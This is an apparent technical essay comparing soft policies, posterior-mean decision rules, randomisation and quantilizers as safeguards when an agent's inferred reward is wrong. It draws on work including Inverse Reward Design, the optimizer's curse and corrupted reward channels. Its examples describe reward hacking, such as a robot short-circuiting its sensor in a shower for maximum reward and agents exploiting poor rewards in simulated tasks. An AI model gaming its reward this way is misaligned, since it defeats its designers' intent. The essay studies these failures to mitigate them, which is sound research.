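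Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of this problem with pictures of clothing. They trained an agent on 10,000 images to guess the label, with a penalty for each wrong guess and up to 20 guesses per image. On new images, the standard agent either got the label right at once or repeated the same wrong guess until it reached the limit. An agent that guessed at random after its first failure did better, and so did one that ruled out labels it had already tried. Randomness can therefore help an agent that would otherwise keep repeating a mistake, but this agent began guessing at random only after a failure, so it needed some memory.

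The same paper shows that it matters where the agent randomises. Suppose an agent faces a series of forks, and the goal is equally likely to be at the end of the all-left path or the all-right path. Reaching the wrong end sends it back to the start. The best memoryless policy picks a direction at random at the first fork and then sticks to it, so it succeeds on half of its rounds. If there are ten forks and the agent departs from its first choice one time in ten at each later fork, it succeeds on at most 19% of its rounds.

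A soft policy can avoid wrong turns if the reward for them is low enough. But the reward then has to reflect how unsure the agent is at each fork, and an entropy bonus added to an ordinary reward doesn't provide that information.

Ghosh and colleagues also tested a method that does track uncertainty. It trains four policies on different samples of the training levels and penalises disagreement between them. On unfamiliar levels of four video games, it clearly beat a standard method with an entropy bonus in three games and matched it in the fourth. The agent was uncertain about new levels rather than about what people wanted, so this result supports the argument only by analogy.

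### The probability that each action is the best

A second argument for the soft policy does not require repeated attempts. Suppose that the true reward of each action equals the inferred reward plus an error, and that the errors are independent across actions. Suppose also that each error comes from a *Gumbel distribution* with scale α, a lopsided bell curve with a standard deviation of about 1.28α. Then the soft policy takes each action with exactly the probability that the action has the highest true reward.

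*ExpBoN* (2026) gives a short proof. Take α = 1. A Gumbel error is below g with probability exp(−e^(−g)), so the true reward of action b is below t with probability exp(−e^(r(b)) e^(−t)). For action a to be the best with a true reward of t, its own reward has to land at t and all the others have to fall below it. Because the errors are independent, these probabilities multiply, and the product is

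e^(r(a)) e^(−t) exp(−Z e^(−t))

where Z is again the sum of exp(r(b)) over all actions. Adding this up over every possible t gives e^(r(a))/Z, the soft policy's probability for a.

Psychologists and economists know this formula from Duncan Luce's and Daniel McFadden's work on how people choose. In those models the noise is in the person's choice, while here it represents the agent's ignorance of the true reward. Choosing each action with the probability that it is the best is called *Thompson sampling*. The agent usually does this by drawing one reward function from its belief and acting as if it were correct.

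The Gumbel shape is mostly a convenience. *Gibbs Sampling with People* (2020) explains that choice models use it because it approximates normally distributed noise and has useful mathematical properties. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the exact formula no longer holds with normal noise. The difference can be small, though. In the two-action example with rewards of 2 and 1, the first action is truly best with probability 0.73 under Gumbel errors and 0.71 under normal errors of the same size.

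Independence matters much more. If two actions are near-copies, whatever makes the inferred reward wrong about one probably makes it wrong about the other, yet the formula gives them two separate chances of being the best. (When errors are correlated within groups of options, statisticians use a different formula, the nested logit, which the textbook chapter *Discrete Choice and Limited Dependent Variables* describes.)

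Even with independent errors, we still need a reason to match these probabilities. In a single choice between the two actions, the hard policy picks the truly best one 73% of the time. The soft policy picks it only 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), because it sometimes takes the second action when the first is better. Thompson sampling makes up for this over many choices, since trying a lower-ranked action shows the agent what that action is worth. An agent whose inferred reward never changes gets no such benefit. (Someone who cares about the amount of reward, and not just about how often the agent is right, would compare expected rewards instead.)

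The two routes also give different temperatures. Suppose a memoryless agent has to keep trying until it finds the truly best action, and it believes the two actions have probabilities 0.73 and 0.27 of being the best. The policy that needs the fewest attempts on average chooses the actions in proportion to the square roots of these probabilities, which gives 0.62 and 0.38. This is a soft policy with a temperature of 2α, and it takes 1.89 attempts on average. At a temperature of α, the policy matches the belief and takes 2. So an agent that knows the size of its reward errors still can't set its temperature without knowing which of these problems it faces.

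### Many candidates and a later check

The case for variety is stronger when an agent proposes many candidates and someone tests them afterwards. In drug discovery, for example, a computer model cheaply scores possible molecules, and a laboratory then makes and tests a batch of them.

Bengio, Jain and colleagues (2021) introduced *generative flow networks*, or GFlowNets, for this kind of task in *Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation*. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to make the probability of each finished object proportional to a positive score R(x). If R(x) = exp(r(x)/α), this is the soft policy's formula applied to finished objects. Bengio and colleagues argue that diversity matters most when the score is itself uncertain. For example, a docking simulation, which estimates how well a molecule binds to a protein, is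 only a stand-in for later laboratory tests.

An ordinary soft policy over the building steps doesn't produce these probabilities if several sequences of steps lead to the same object. As Bengio and colleagues show, it weights each object by the number of routes to it. This is also a problem when searching for an unknown goal. Suppose two goals are equally likely and equally rewarded, but nine routes lead to the first and one to the second. A soft policy that counts entropy at every step reaches the first goal 90% of the time. Finding the right goal then takes 5.6 attempts on average, compared with 2 for a policy that tries each goal half the time.

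In their main test, Bengio and colleagues generated molecules to bind to a particular protein, using a learned model of docking scores as the reward. The average similarity among each method's 1,000 best molecules was 0.44 for the GFlowNet and 0.62 for a standard reinforcement-learning method, on a scale where 1 means two molecules have the same recorded features. *Cell Morphology-Guided Small Molecule Generation with GFlowNets* (2024) compared a GFlowNet with soft actor-critic, a common algorithm for training soft policies. The two methods achieved similar rewards, but the GFlowNet's best molecules were more varied.

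Neither comparison shows that variety protects against a wrong score. A second experiment by Bengio and colleagues comes closer to showing this. They fitted a model to the docking scores of 2,000 molecules, then repeatedly generated 200 more, ran the real docking program on them and updated the model. The GFlowNet found better molecules than a competing sampling method or random selection. The experiment treated the docking program's scores as correct, though, so it covered errors in the learned model but not in docking itself. According to *DOCKSTRING* (2021), docking favours large, fatty molecules, which tend to make poor drugs. That bias could inflate the scores of every molecule in a batch, even if the molecules were very different.

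Langevin, Bianciotto and Vuilleumier (2024) explain in *Balancing exploration and exploitation in de novo drug design* that diversity helps when the aim is to find at least one success and similar molecules tend to fail together. If a higher score means a higher probability of success, the best single molecule to test is the one with the highest score, and a batch of the top scorers gives the most successes on average.

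Suppose A and A′ are near-copies of each other, each with a 60% chance of success, and B is a different kind of molecule with a 50% chance. The laboratory can test two of the three.

| Batch | Expected successes | At least one success, if A and A′ succeed or fail together | At least one success, if all outcomes are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and A′ | 1.2 | 60% | 84% |
| A and B | 1.1 | 80% | 80% |

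If outcomes are independent, choosing the top scorers is best on both counts. The argument for a varied batch therefore relies on similar candidates sharing errors that different ones don't, whereas the Gumbel argument assumes that candidates share no errors.

The argument also supports variety, which doesn't require randomness. A soft policy draws candidates by score, so a large family of near-copies with good scores will fill much of the batch. Langevin and colleagues instead subtract a penalty for each pair of molecules that are too similar, and *OPDiv* (2026) picks the set with the highest average score that meets an explicit diversity requirement.

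Testing makes the weaker candidates worth including, because the laboratory can keep the best molecule and discard the failures, each of which uses up only one test. An agent that takes a single irreversible action cannot discard failures this way. If it can use A or B only once, choosing A succeeds 60% of the time, while choosing between them at random succeeds 55% of the time. Even a batch of attempts is much less attractive when a failure can do lasting harm, because each failed candidate does that harm before it can be discarded.

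## The view that uncertainty about the reward should be averaged, not randomised over

An agent with one irreversible choice should take the option more likely to succeed, and the same reasoning extends to rewards of any kind. Suppose the agent has a belief about the true reward R, in the form of a probability for each reward function that might be the true one. Let m(a) be the average of R(a) under that belief. If the belief takes account of all the evidence, m(a) is the *posterior mean* of action a. The expected true reward of a policy is then

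E[Σ π(a) R(a)] = Σ π(a) m(a)

A policy's expected reward is a weighted average of the posterior means m(a), so it can't exceed the largest of them. Always taking an action with the highest posterior mean is therefore optimal. Randomising among actions that tie for the highest mean leaves the expected reward unchanged.

The argument also applies to decisions with many steps. If the belief stays fixed while the agent acts, averaging the possible rewards for each state and action gives an ordinary decision problem with reward m(s, a), which has at least one optimal policy that never randomises. If the agent learns as it goes, it may have good reason to try unfamiliar actions, but the best plan can still be a deterministic function of what it has seen, as it was for the earlier agent that ruled out each failed option in turn.

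On this view, reward errors should be handled in the estimate of the reward. Suppose action A's inferred reward and expected true reward are both 2. Action B's inferred reward is 2.1, but there is an even chance that its true reward is −12.1 instead, so its expected true reward is −5.

| Policy | Probability of B | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hard, using the inferred rewards | 1 | −5 |
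| Soft at α = 1, using the inferred rewards | 0.52 | −1.67 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | −1.50 |
| Always the action with the higher posterior mean | 0 | 2 |

The soft policy is much better than the hard one here, but only because the hard one is so bad. B has the higher inferred reward, so a soft policy takes B at least half the time at any temperature, and its expected true reward never rises above −1.50. If the agent uses the posterior means instead, the choice between soft and hard hardly matters. A soft policy at α = 1 then takes B about once in 1,100 tries and earns 1.99.

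### How correlation enters the belief

The agent accounts for shared errors when it works out the mean reward for each action, even though the formula for expected reward contains just one mean per action and no correlations.

Suppose a reward model scores two long answers at 2 and 1.8 and a short answer at 0.9. The agent knows that the short answer's score is accurate and that each long answer's score contains an error with mean 0 and variance 1. Before seeing any scores, it believed that the true rewards of the long answers were independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

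If the two errors are independent, half of each high score is probably error, so the posterior means are 1.0 and 0.9, and the first long answer is the best choice. Suppose instead that the model makes a single error about length, which affects both long answers equally. The second high score is then evidence that the model overrates long answers in general. The best estimate of the shared error is (2 + 1.8)/3, or 1.27, which leaves posterior means of 0.73 and 0.53. The short answer, at 0.9, is now the best choice.

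The error in each score is the same size in both cases, and only the correlation differs. A soft policy that uses the scores behaves identically in both. At α = 1, it gives a long answer 85% of the time. If the error is shared, it earns 0.68 on average, less than the 0.73 from always giving the top-scoring answer.

### The optimizer's curse

Even when estimates of the actions' values are right on average, the highest estimate tends to be too high, because an action can rank first by being good or by being overrated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect the *optimizer's curse*. The decision-maker's *disappointment* is the estimated value of the chosen action minus its true value.

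Suppose ten actions are all truly worth 0, and the estimate of each one's worth has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The largest of the ten errors averages 1.54, so an agent that picks the action with the highest estimate expects 1.54 on average and gets 0.

Correlation makes the disappointment smaller. If every pair of errors has a correlation of 0.5, each error is the sum of a part common to all ten actions and a part of its own, and each part has a standard deviation of 0.71. The common part doesn't affect which action comes out on top, and it averages zero. Only the actions' own parts do, and the largest of those averages 1.54 × 0.71 = 1.09. (The common part still makes the result less predictable.)

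A policy that ignores the estimates and picks among the ten at random has no disappointment on average, but it earns 0, the same as the disappointed agent. Spreading probability narrows the gap between estimated and actual reward, but in this case only because the policy's estimated reward is lower.

Smith and Winkler's three-option example distinguishes disappointment from bad choices. The errors in the estimates are again independent with a standard deviation of 1, and the true values are evenly spaced. The figures below come from their 2007 correction to the original paper, issued after they found that a mistake in their simulation had made the disappointment shrink too quickly.

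| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

Disappointment is largest when the options are equally good, and then it doesn't matter which one is chosen. Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, likewise says that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate of what the decision will bring, and that the decision itself may be fine.

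The decision can go wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. The standard remedy is to pull each estimate towards what the agent expected beforehand, and to pull harder on the noisier ones. Suppose that true values have a prior mean μ and variance σ², and that an estimate v has no systematic bias and an error variance of τ². With normal distributions, the posterior mean is

(σ² v + τ² μ)/(σ² + τ²)

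If μ = 0 and σ² = 1, an estimate of 2 with an error variance of 0.1 becomes 1.82, while an estimate of 2.1 with an error variance of 1 becomes 1.05, so the ranking reverses. A temperature can't reverse the ranking, because it applies equally to every action, however noisy the action's estimate is. If all the estimates are equally noisy and have the same prior, the correction shrinks them in the same proportion and the ranking stays the same, so the hard policy already chose the right action and only its forecast of the reward was wrong.

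Vilkkumaa and Liesiö (2022), in *What causes post-decision disappointment?*, prove that choosing by posterior mean removes expected disappointment for any distributions, provided the agent has the right ones. They also measured the curse in 5,610 California highway projects, where final costs exceeded the chosen bids by a total of $2.77 billion, or 11%. In their model, only about 24% of the overrun comes from a general tendency to bid too low, and the rest comes from picking the lowest bid. The split depends on their assumptions about how true costs vary among the losing contractors, since nobody observes those costs.

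### Inverse Reward Design

To use posterior means, an agent needs a belief about the true reward, and a designer's reward function doesn't provide one. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to obtain this belief. In the paper's example, an engineer writes a reward for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. She never thinks about lava, so the reward doesn't penalise it, and the robot later encounters some.

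Their method treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants in the environments she had in mind. It assumes that she tends to write rewards that lead to good behaviour there:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × the true reward that a robot following the written one would earn in training)

The number β measures how good she is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Since the training environment contained no lava, a reward that penalises lava and one that doesn't would have led to the same behaviour there. The evidence can't separate them, and the robot remains uncertain about lava while being fairly sure about grass and dirt. (The method does contain a soft policy, but only as the designer's model of how the robot will act in training.)

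Inverse Reward Design first forms a belief about the true reward, and risk aversion enters only when the robot plans. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that maximising expected reward is the same as planning with the mean reward, and they reject it because it ignores the uncertainty in that belief. Their robot instead samples possible rewards from its belief and chooses the route that does best under the worst of them. One version applies a single worst reward to the whole route, and the other picks the worst reward separately at every step. The second is more cautious and worked better in their tests, probably because no single sampled reward had to assign low values to every kind of terrain at once.

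They tested the method on grid maps that had no lava in training and 5% lava in the test. A robot using the method crossed lava less often than one that took the written reward literally. This was also true in a harder version, where the robot had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers describing each square. In another test, two sensors that had agreed in training disagreed about some new squares, and the cautious robot went to a target that both sensors recognised.

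These results support representing the uncertainty, but they don't show that averaging over it is a mistake. Suppose crossing the lava saves 1 unit of reward, and the lava is worth either +10 or −10 with equal probability. The lava's mean value is 0, so a robot that maximises expected reward crosses. It would go around if it thought the probability that lava was bad was more than 55%. A defender of averaging can say that the robot needed a better prior, since most unfamiliar things that a designer forgets to mention are not beneficial. Worst-case planning makes the robot go around without that knowledge, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that their robot would also avoid a giant pot of gold it had never seen before.

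Worst-case planning also requires a reference point. Adding a constant to one possible reward function doesn't change the choices of an agent that averages over the possible functions, but it can change which function is the worst. The researchers therefore had to choose a reference point, and the average conditions of the training environment worked best.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan, 2018), returned to planning with the average reward. The researchers asked people to write a separate reward for each of several environments, then combined these into one belief by a similar method. In their user studies, this led to 69.8% less regret in new environments than asking people for a single reward that suited every environment. They didn't compare averaging with worst-case planning, so the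 two papers don't show which is the better use of the belief.

### If the belief is wrong

The linearity argument depends on the agent's belief about the reward, which may be a bad one. A reader of Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* complained that it isn't obvious which prior to use, and this is a problem for every method in this section. *Inverse Reward Design* warns that its method can't be expected to work unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. It also assumes that the designer's errors are independent, although the researchers planned to study systematic ones.

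Maximising expected reward under a faulty belief also reintroduces the optimizer's curse, because the action with the highest posterior mean may be the one whose reward the agent overestimates most. How much this matters depends on the fault. Suppose ten actions have true rewards drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the errors in the agent's estimates have a standard deviation of 3, but the agent thinks it is 1. The agent will expect a reward of about 2.4 from its chosen action and get about 0.5 on average. It still chooses the same action as it would if it knew the true standard deviation, because it misjudges the error in all ten estimates by the same amount.

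The damage is worse if the belief leaves out a possibility that affects only some actions. In the earlier example, an agent that never considered that B might be worth −12.1 would give B a posterior mean of 2.1 and take it every time, for an expected true reward of −5. The soft policy gets −1.67, so it seems to offer useful protection against a gap in the belief. I think this is the strongest reply that supporters of soft policies have to the argument from linearity.

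Anyone who recommends the soft policy must suspect that the agent's belief about the reward is wrong, but that suspicion is also a belief, and the same averaging applies to it. If a designer thinks that top-scoring actions are often disasters, the best rule given that belief is deterministic, such as taking the second-best action or the best action of a familiar kind.

If expected reward is the goal and the belief about the reward captures everything someone knows, maximising expected reward is never the wrong procedure. But people can rarely write down everything they know, and an agent can rarely compute with it. A soft policy may then be a reasonable, simpler substitute, but whether it is depends on how the errors in the reward are actually distributed, which can't be determined from the theorems about entropy.

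### When randomising helps

Randomising can also help an agent whose goal is something other than expected reward. Delage, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2016), in *"Dice"-sion making under uncertainty*, use a bet on an urn of red and blue balls in unknown proportions. The player names a colour and draws a ball, losing $1 if the colours match and winning $1 if they don't. The urn might contain only the colour the player names, so the worst-case expected result is a loss of $1. If the player instead picks the colour by tossing a fair coin, the expected result is $0 whatever is in the urn.

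As in rock-paper-scissors, this works only if the adversary has to choose before the draw. The worst case is then

min over R of Σ π(a) R(a)

which can be highest for a mixture. If the adversary can wait for the draw, the worst case becomes Σ π(a) min R(a), which is another weighted average, and some single action is again optimal. (By the minimax theorem, the best mixture in the first game is also optimal under the least favourable belief about R, but the actions it mixes all tie there.) The agent also has to stick to its plan. Once the coin has chosen red, the player holds the same bet on red whose worst case was a loss of $1, and may be tempted to toss again.

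In Delage and colleagues' second example, the benefit of randomising depends on whether the projects can all fail together. A manager must choose one of five projects, with expected values between $0.52 million and $3.06 million. An adversary can worsen the projects' odds, but has a limited budget to divide among them, enough to ruin any one of the three most valuable. The best single project guarantees $0.50 million. (Delage and colleagues identify it as project 5, but by their own figures the worst case is −$0.51 million for project 5 and $0.50 million for project 1.) Choosing projects 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 47%, 30% and 23% guarantees $1.48 million, because the adversary can't ruin all three. If one shock could hit every project at full strength, the same mixture would guarantee −$0.17 million, and project 1 alone would be the safest choice.

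Ordinary risk aversion applies a concave function to the reward from each outcome. This doesn't justify randomising, because the policy's score is still linear in the action probabilities. Randomising can help if the agent instead applies the concave function to the policy's average reward under each reward function. Suppose there are two equally likely reward functions. Action A earns 1 under the first and 0 under the second, and B does the reverse. If the agent takes the square root of each outcome's reward, A, B and every mixture of them score 0.5. If it takes the square root of the policy's average reward under each reward function, A and B still score 0.5, but an even mixture scores √0.5, or about 0.71.

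The average matters when the agent acts many times under the same unknown reward. Over 1,000 rounds, always taking A earns either 1,000 or nothing, while an even mixture earns about 500 either way. Someone who wants to avoid earning nothing has a reason to randomise, but alternating between A and B would work equally well, and neither helps someone who cares only about the expected total. Many draws also help when only the best result counts, as in drug discovery, or when the agent must keep trying until it succeeds, as in the memoryless search.

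The other common reason to randomise is to limit regret. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that randomising can reduce the largest possible regret because the decision-maker can then choose any probabilities, whereas a deterministic choice allows only 0 and 1. In the earlier example, where the inferred reward might be wrong, taking the first action 25% of the time limited the regret to 0.75, compared with 1 for the best deterministic policy.

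None of this justifies the soft policy's particular probabilities. In the regret example, the soft policy at α = 1 did worse than always taking the second action. Among the five projects, the best mixture gives project 3 the highest probability, although projects 4 and 5 have higher expected values. A soft policy always gives the highest probability to the project with the highest expected value. At α = 1, with values in millions of dollars, the soft policy guarantees $0.87 million. That is more than any single project guarantees, but raising the temperature never lifts the guarantee above about $1.06 million.

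## The view that a policy should stay close to trusted behaviour

A fourth view holds that protection comes from limiting how far an agent may depart from behaviour that people already trust, not from randomness itself. An agent that chooses at random among mostly disastrous actions is in danger however evenly it chooses. Copying a reliable person is fairly safe, even if that person always does the same thing.

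Jessica Taylor turned this idea into a precise rule, the *quantilizer*, which her employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented in MIRI's *New paper* (2015). It needs an inferred reward r, a reference policy π₀ and a fraction q. Rank the actions by inferred reward, and go down the ranking until the actions passed so far make up a fraction q of the reference policy's probability. (If the last action straddles the line, count only part of its probability.) Then draw from those actions in proportion to how often the reference takes them:

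π(a) = π₀(a)/q for actions in the top fraction q, and 0 for the rest

The reference might be a model of what a competent person would do. With q = 0.01, the agent behaves like that person on the best 1% of occasions, ranked by the inferred reward. With q = 1 it copies the person, and as q goes to 0 it takes the highest-scoring action that the person would ever take.

### The guarantee

Let c(a) be a hidden cost, meaning any harm that the inferred reward leaves out. It can be anything that is never negative. The quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the reference does, so π(a) c(a) ≤ π₀(a) c(a)/q for every action. Adding these up gives

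Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ π₀(a) c(a)

The expected hidden cost is at most 1/q times its value under the reference, which is 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01. The proof makes no assumption about how costs are distributed across actions, so the bound holds whether the costs are independent or all caused by a single mistake.

The quantilizer also earns the most inferred reward of any policy with this guarantee. If a policy took some action more than 1/q times as often as the reference, a cost that fell on that action alone would break the bound. Every policy with the guarantee must therefore satisfy π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q, and the quantilizer maximizes inferred reward under this cap by giving the highest-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. A commenter on *Explained simply quantilizers* considers this optimality result the important part of Taylor's work, since many other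 methods also keep a policy near a safe one.

The same commenter suggests drawing N actions from the reference policy and taking the best, which is simpler and almost as good. An action *a* can be chosen only if it is drawn, which happens with probability at most N π₀(a), so expected hidden harm is at most N times what it is under the reference policy.

### An inferred reward that is accurate on average

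In *Another view of quantilizers* (2016), Taylor derives the same policy from an assumption about the inferred reward. Suppose its average error under the reference, ignoring sign, is at most k. It may be badly wrong about some actions, provided that the reference rarely takes them. An adversary who can choose any true reward within this limit will spend the whole allowance on overrating, and will put it on the actions whose probability the agent has raised most. A quantilizer's worst-case reward is then at least

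E[r] − k/q

where E[r] is its expected inferred reward. Taylor shows that some quantilizer has the best worst case of any policy. She also lets the agent do nothing, for a reward of zero, and it acts only if its guarantee is positive.

To see the trade-off, suppose that the reference's actions have inferred rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that k = 0.005.

| q | Expected inferred reward | Largest expected loss from overrating | Guarantee |
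|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (copying the reference) | 0.50 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.00 |

Going from q = 0.1 to q = 0.01 adds less than 0.05 to the inferred reward but multiplies the possible loss by ten. The best choice here is q = √(2k) = 0.1. If k were zero, the agent could safely take the best action the reference ever takes. If all the actions had the same score, it should copy the reference.

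### A soft policy and a quantilizer on the same problem

Suppose the reference treats 1,000 actions as equally likely, and one has an inferred reward of 10 while the others have 0. A soft policy at α = 1 takes the high-scoring action with probability e¹⁰/(e¹⁰ + 999), or about 96%. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 picks at random from the high-scoring action and nine others, so it takes the high-scoring action 10% of the time.

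If the score is right, this caution is expensive, because the soft policy earns 9.57 and the quantilizer earns 1. But suppose that the high-scoring action has a hidden cost of 50. The soft policy then loses 47.8 to it on average and the quantilizer loses 5. (Both would have done better to copy the reference, which loses 0.05.)

At a higher temperature, α = 2.12, the soft policy would also have taken the high-scoring action only 10% of the time. But if the inferred reward of that action were 20 instead of 10, the same soft policy would take it 92% of the time, while the quantilizer would still take it 10% of the time. The quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so inflating the score further does not make the action more likely, whereas it does for a soft policy at any temperature chosen in advance.

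Penalising KL divergence from the reference doesn't fix this. The best policy under that penalty is, as before, a soft policy relative to the reference, so the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) grows exponentially with r(a) until π(a) approaches 1. The penalty falls on the average logarithm of this ratio, which can be modest while one ratio is enormous. The quantilizer with q = 0.01 has a KL divergence of log 100, or 4.61. A policy with the same divergence could put 75% of its probability on one of the 1,000 actions. If the reference took some action once in a million times, a policy with that divergence could take it 38% of the time, which is 380,000 times as often. The quantilizer could take it at most once in 10,000 times. (This difference matters most when reward errors are heavy-tailed, and a chi-squared penalty narrows it.)

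The two guarantees also measure errors differently. The quantilizer's bound depends only on the plain average of the hidden cost under the reference, which is 0.05 for the cost of 50. The soft policy's budget averages exponentials, so at α = 1 the same cost requires a budget of 43.

### When the best-looking actions share a flaw

Now suppose that ten of the 1,000 actions score 10, all because of the same error, and that each causes the hidden harm of 50. These ten make up the top 1%, so the quantilizer with q = 0.01 always picks one of them and causes that harm. The soft policy does so more than 99% of the time.

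The theorem still holds. The reference picks a flawed action 1% of the time, for an average loss of 0.5, so the bound is 100 times 0.5, or 50. But this bound is useless, because anyone who knew that the flaw causes a loss of 50 already knew that the agent couldn't lose more than that to it.

If a flaw affects a fraction f of the reference's behaviour, the quantilizer takes a flawed action with probability at most f/q. This bound is informative only when q is larger than f. Raising q to 0.1 in the example brings 90 unflawed actions into the draw and cuts the expected cost to 5, but makes the quantilizer less selective. The guarantee still holds when many actions share a flaw, but the shared flaw raises the reference's average cost, which the theorem doesn't limit. A designer who finds that the top-scoring action is flawed therefore still needs to know how many of the next hundred have the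 same flaw.

### Corrupted rewards

In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) centre their analysis on this count of good and bad options. Their agent observes a reward between 0 and 1 in each state, but this reward is wrong in some states. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor and produces the maximum reading.

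The assumptions allow at most m of the n states to be corrupt, but they don't limit the size of the errors, so a corrupt state can look perfect and be worthless. The agent must be able to get from any state to any other and to stay in any state. Good states must also be common, meaning that for every threshold δ, at most a fraction δ of the states have a true reward below δ. For example, at least half the states must have a true reward of at least 0.5.

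Their quantilising agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, and stays there. At least (1 − δ)n states pass the threshold and at most m of those are corrupt, so the agent's average true reward is at least

δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)n))

The best threshold is δ = 1 − √(m/n), which gives a regret of at most 1 − (1 − √(m/n))² per step. This bound is about 0.06 if 0.1% of the states are corrupt and 0.75 if a quarter of them are.

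They also prove that, under the same assumptions, worst-case regret can be close to 1 both for an agent that maximises observed reward and for a Bayesian agent that maximises expected true reward. Because this result concerns the worst case, it is a weaker objection to averaging over uncertainty than it seems. Unless the Bayesian agent can learn which states are corrupt, it settles on one favourite state, and the adversary corrupts that one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that randomising would achieve nothing if the corrupt states were scattered at random. They defend the adversarial assumption by pointing out that in examples like the shower, the corrupt states are the ones the agent prefers.

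What the agent randomises over also matters. In another of their examples, one action leads to an honest state with a reward slightly below 1, and all the others lead to a single corrupt state that looks perfect but is worth nothing. With 1,000 actions, a soft policy reaches the honest state less than once in 1,000 tries at any temperature. Their agent randomises over the two states instead, so it reaches the honest one half the time. A quantilizer whose reference was uniform over actions would do as badly as the soft policy, so the agent's advantage here comes from randomising over states rather than actions.

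They ran a small experiment on a grid of 25 tiles. One tile was corrupt, with an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9. They compared the quantilising agent with Q-learning and a softmax version of Q-learning, over 100 runs of a million steps each. Q-learning is a standard method that mostly takes the action with the highest estimated value.

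| Goal tiles | True reward, Q-learning | True reward, softmax | True reward, quantilising agent (δ = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The quantilising agent clearly did best with two or four goals, though its results varied a lot between runs, as expected of an agent that makes one random choice and sticks to it. The result with one goal is odd, because an even draw between the goal and the corrupt tile should have earned about 0.45. The researchers also tried thresholds of 0.2 and 0.5, which admit exactly the same tiles, and at 0.2 the agent earned 0.38. The agent they tested evidently didn't quite follow their definition. The grid also violates their assumption about good states, since most tiles are worth only 0.1, so the experiment illustrates the idea but doesn't test the theorem.

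### Hidden benefits

Taylor's guarantee covers harms that the inferred reward leaves out. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, asks what happens if the inferred reward can also leave out benefits. Suppose the reference takes actions A and B equally often, and the inferred reward overrates A by 10 and underrates B by 10, so the average error is zero. If A scores slightly higher than B, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 always takes A, and its true reward is 10 lower than its inferred reward. It never takes B, whose hidden benefit offset A's hidden harm in the reference.

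Let k now be the average error with overrating and underrating allowed to cancel, and suppose that no action is underrated by more than b. Carey proves that the guarantee becomes

E[r] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q

With q = 0.01, the last term is 99b. If neither hidden benefits nor hidden costs are limited, only copying the reference exactly gives a guarantee. If hidden costs are limited but hidden benefits aren't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the reference or maximising the inferred reward, never from a policy in between.

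Carey argues in *When to use quantilization* (2019) that a fully general task probably belongs in the unlimited category, because ordinary human actions have complicated long-term effects, both good and bad. That leaves narrower tasks, where doing somewhat better than a person is enough and the person has written down or demonstrated everything important. Measuring overrating alone, so that benefits can't offset it, also avoids the problem, but then k may be very large for ordinary behaviour.

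Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor rewards. In one, a car had to reach a finishing line on a hill but earned reward for being far to the right. In another, a hopping robot meant to move forward earned reward for leaning forward. The third was a pinball game in which a player could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, a tactic the imagined designer disliked. For each task, Carey ranked between 380 and 3,835 human attempts by the poor reward and trained networks to imitate the highest-ranked ones.

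The quantilizers beat ordinary reinforcement learning on the true reward in all three tasks. In the hopping task, the q = 0.01 quantilizer did much better than plain imitation of all the attempts, but in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse. The pinball game was the only task with a theoretical guarantee. These results support staying near human behaviour much more than they support selecting the top fraction of it.

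### More than one decision

The factor of 1/q applies to a single draw. If an agent makes ten decisions and quantilizes each with q = 0.1, a particular sequence of ten actions can become 10¹⁰ times as likely as it was under the reference. This is harmless if the hidden cost of a sequence is the sum of the costs of its steps, because each step's expected cost still rises at most tenfold, but not if the cost depends on the combination of actions. For example, typing any one letter is ordinary, but typing the right eight in a row may unlock someone's account.

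*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilizers to problems with many steps by adding a penalty to the reward, and shows how to compute the resulting policy efficiently, but it assumes that costs are independent across steps. The alternative, quantilizing whole plans, keeps the original guarantee for any cost. However, a factor of 10 spread over ten decisions averages only 1.26 per decision, so the agent can't be very selective about any of them.

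### Setting q from data

A designer can use Taylor's result to choose q given k, the average error under the reference. A 2023 proposal is to get k from a *generalisation bound*, an upper limit on a learned model's average error on new examples from the same source as its training data. The designer tests the reward model on held-out examples, adds a margin for chance variation, and picks the policy with the best worst case over all the true rewards that fit the result. If the bound limits the average size of the error, this policy is a quantilizer. If it limits log-loss, the policy sometimes also leaves out the highest-scoring actions, because the estimates there are too noisy to trust.

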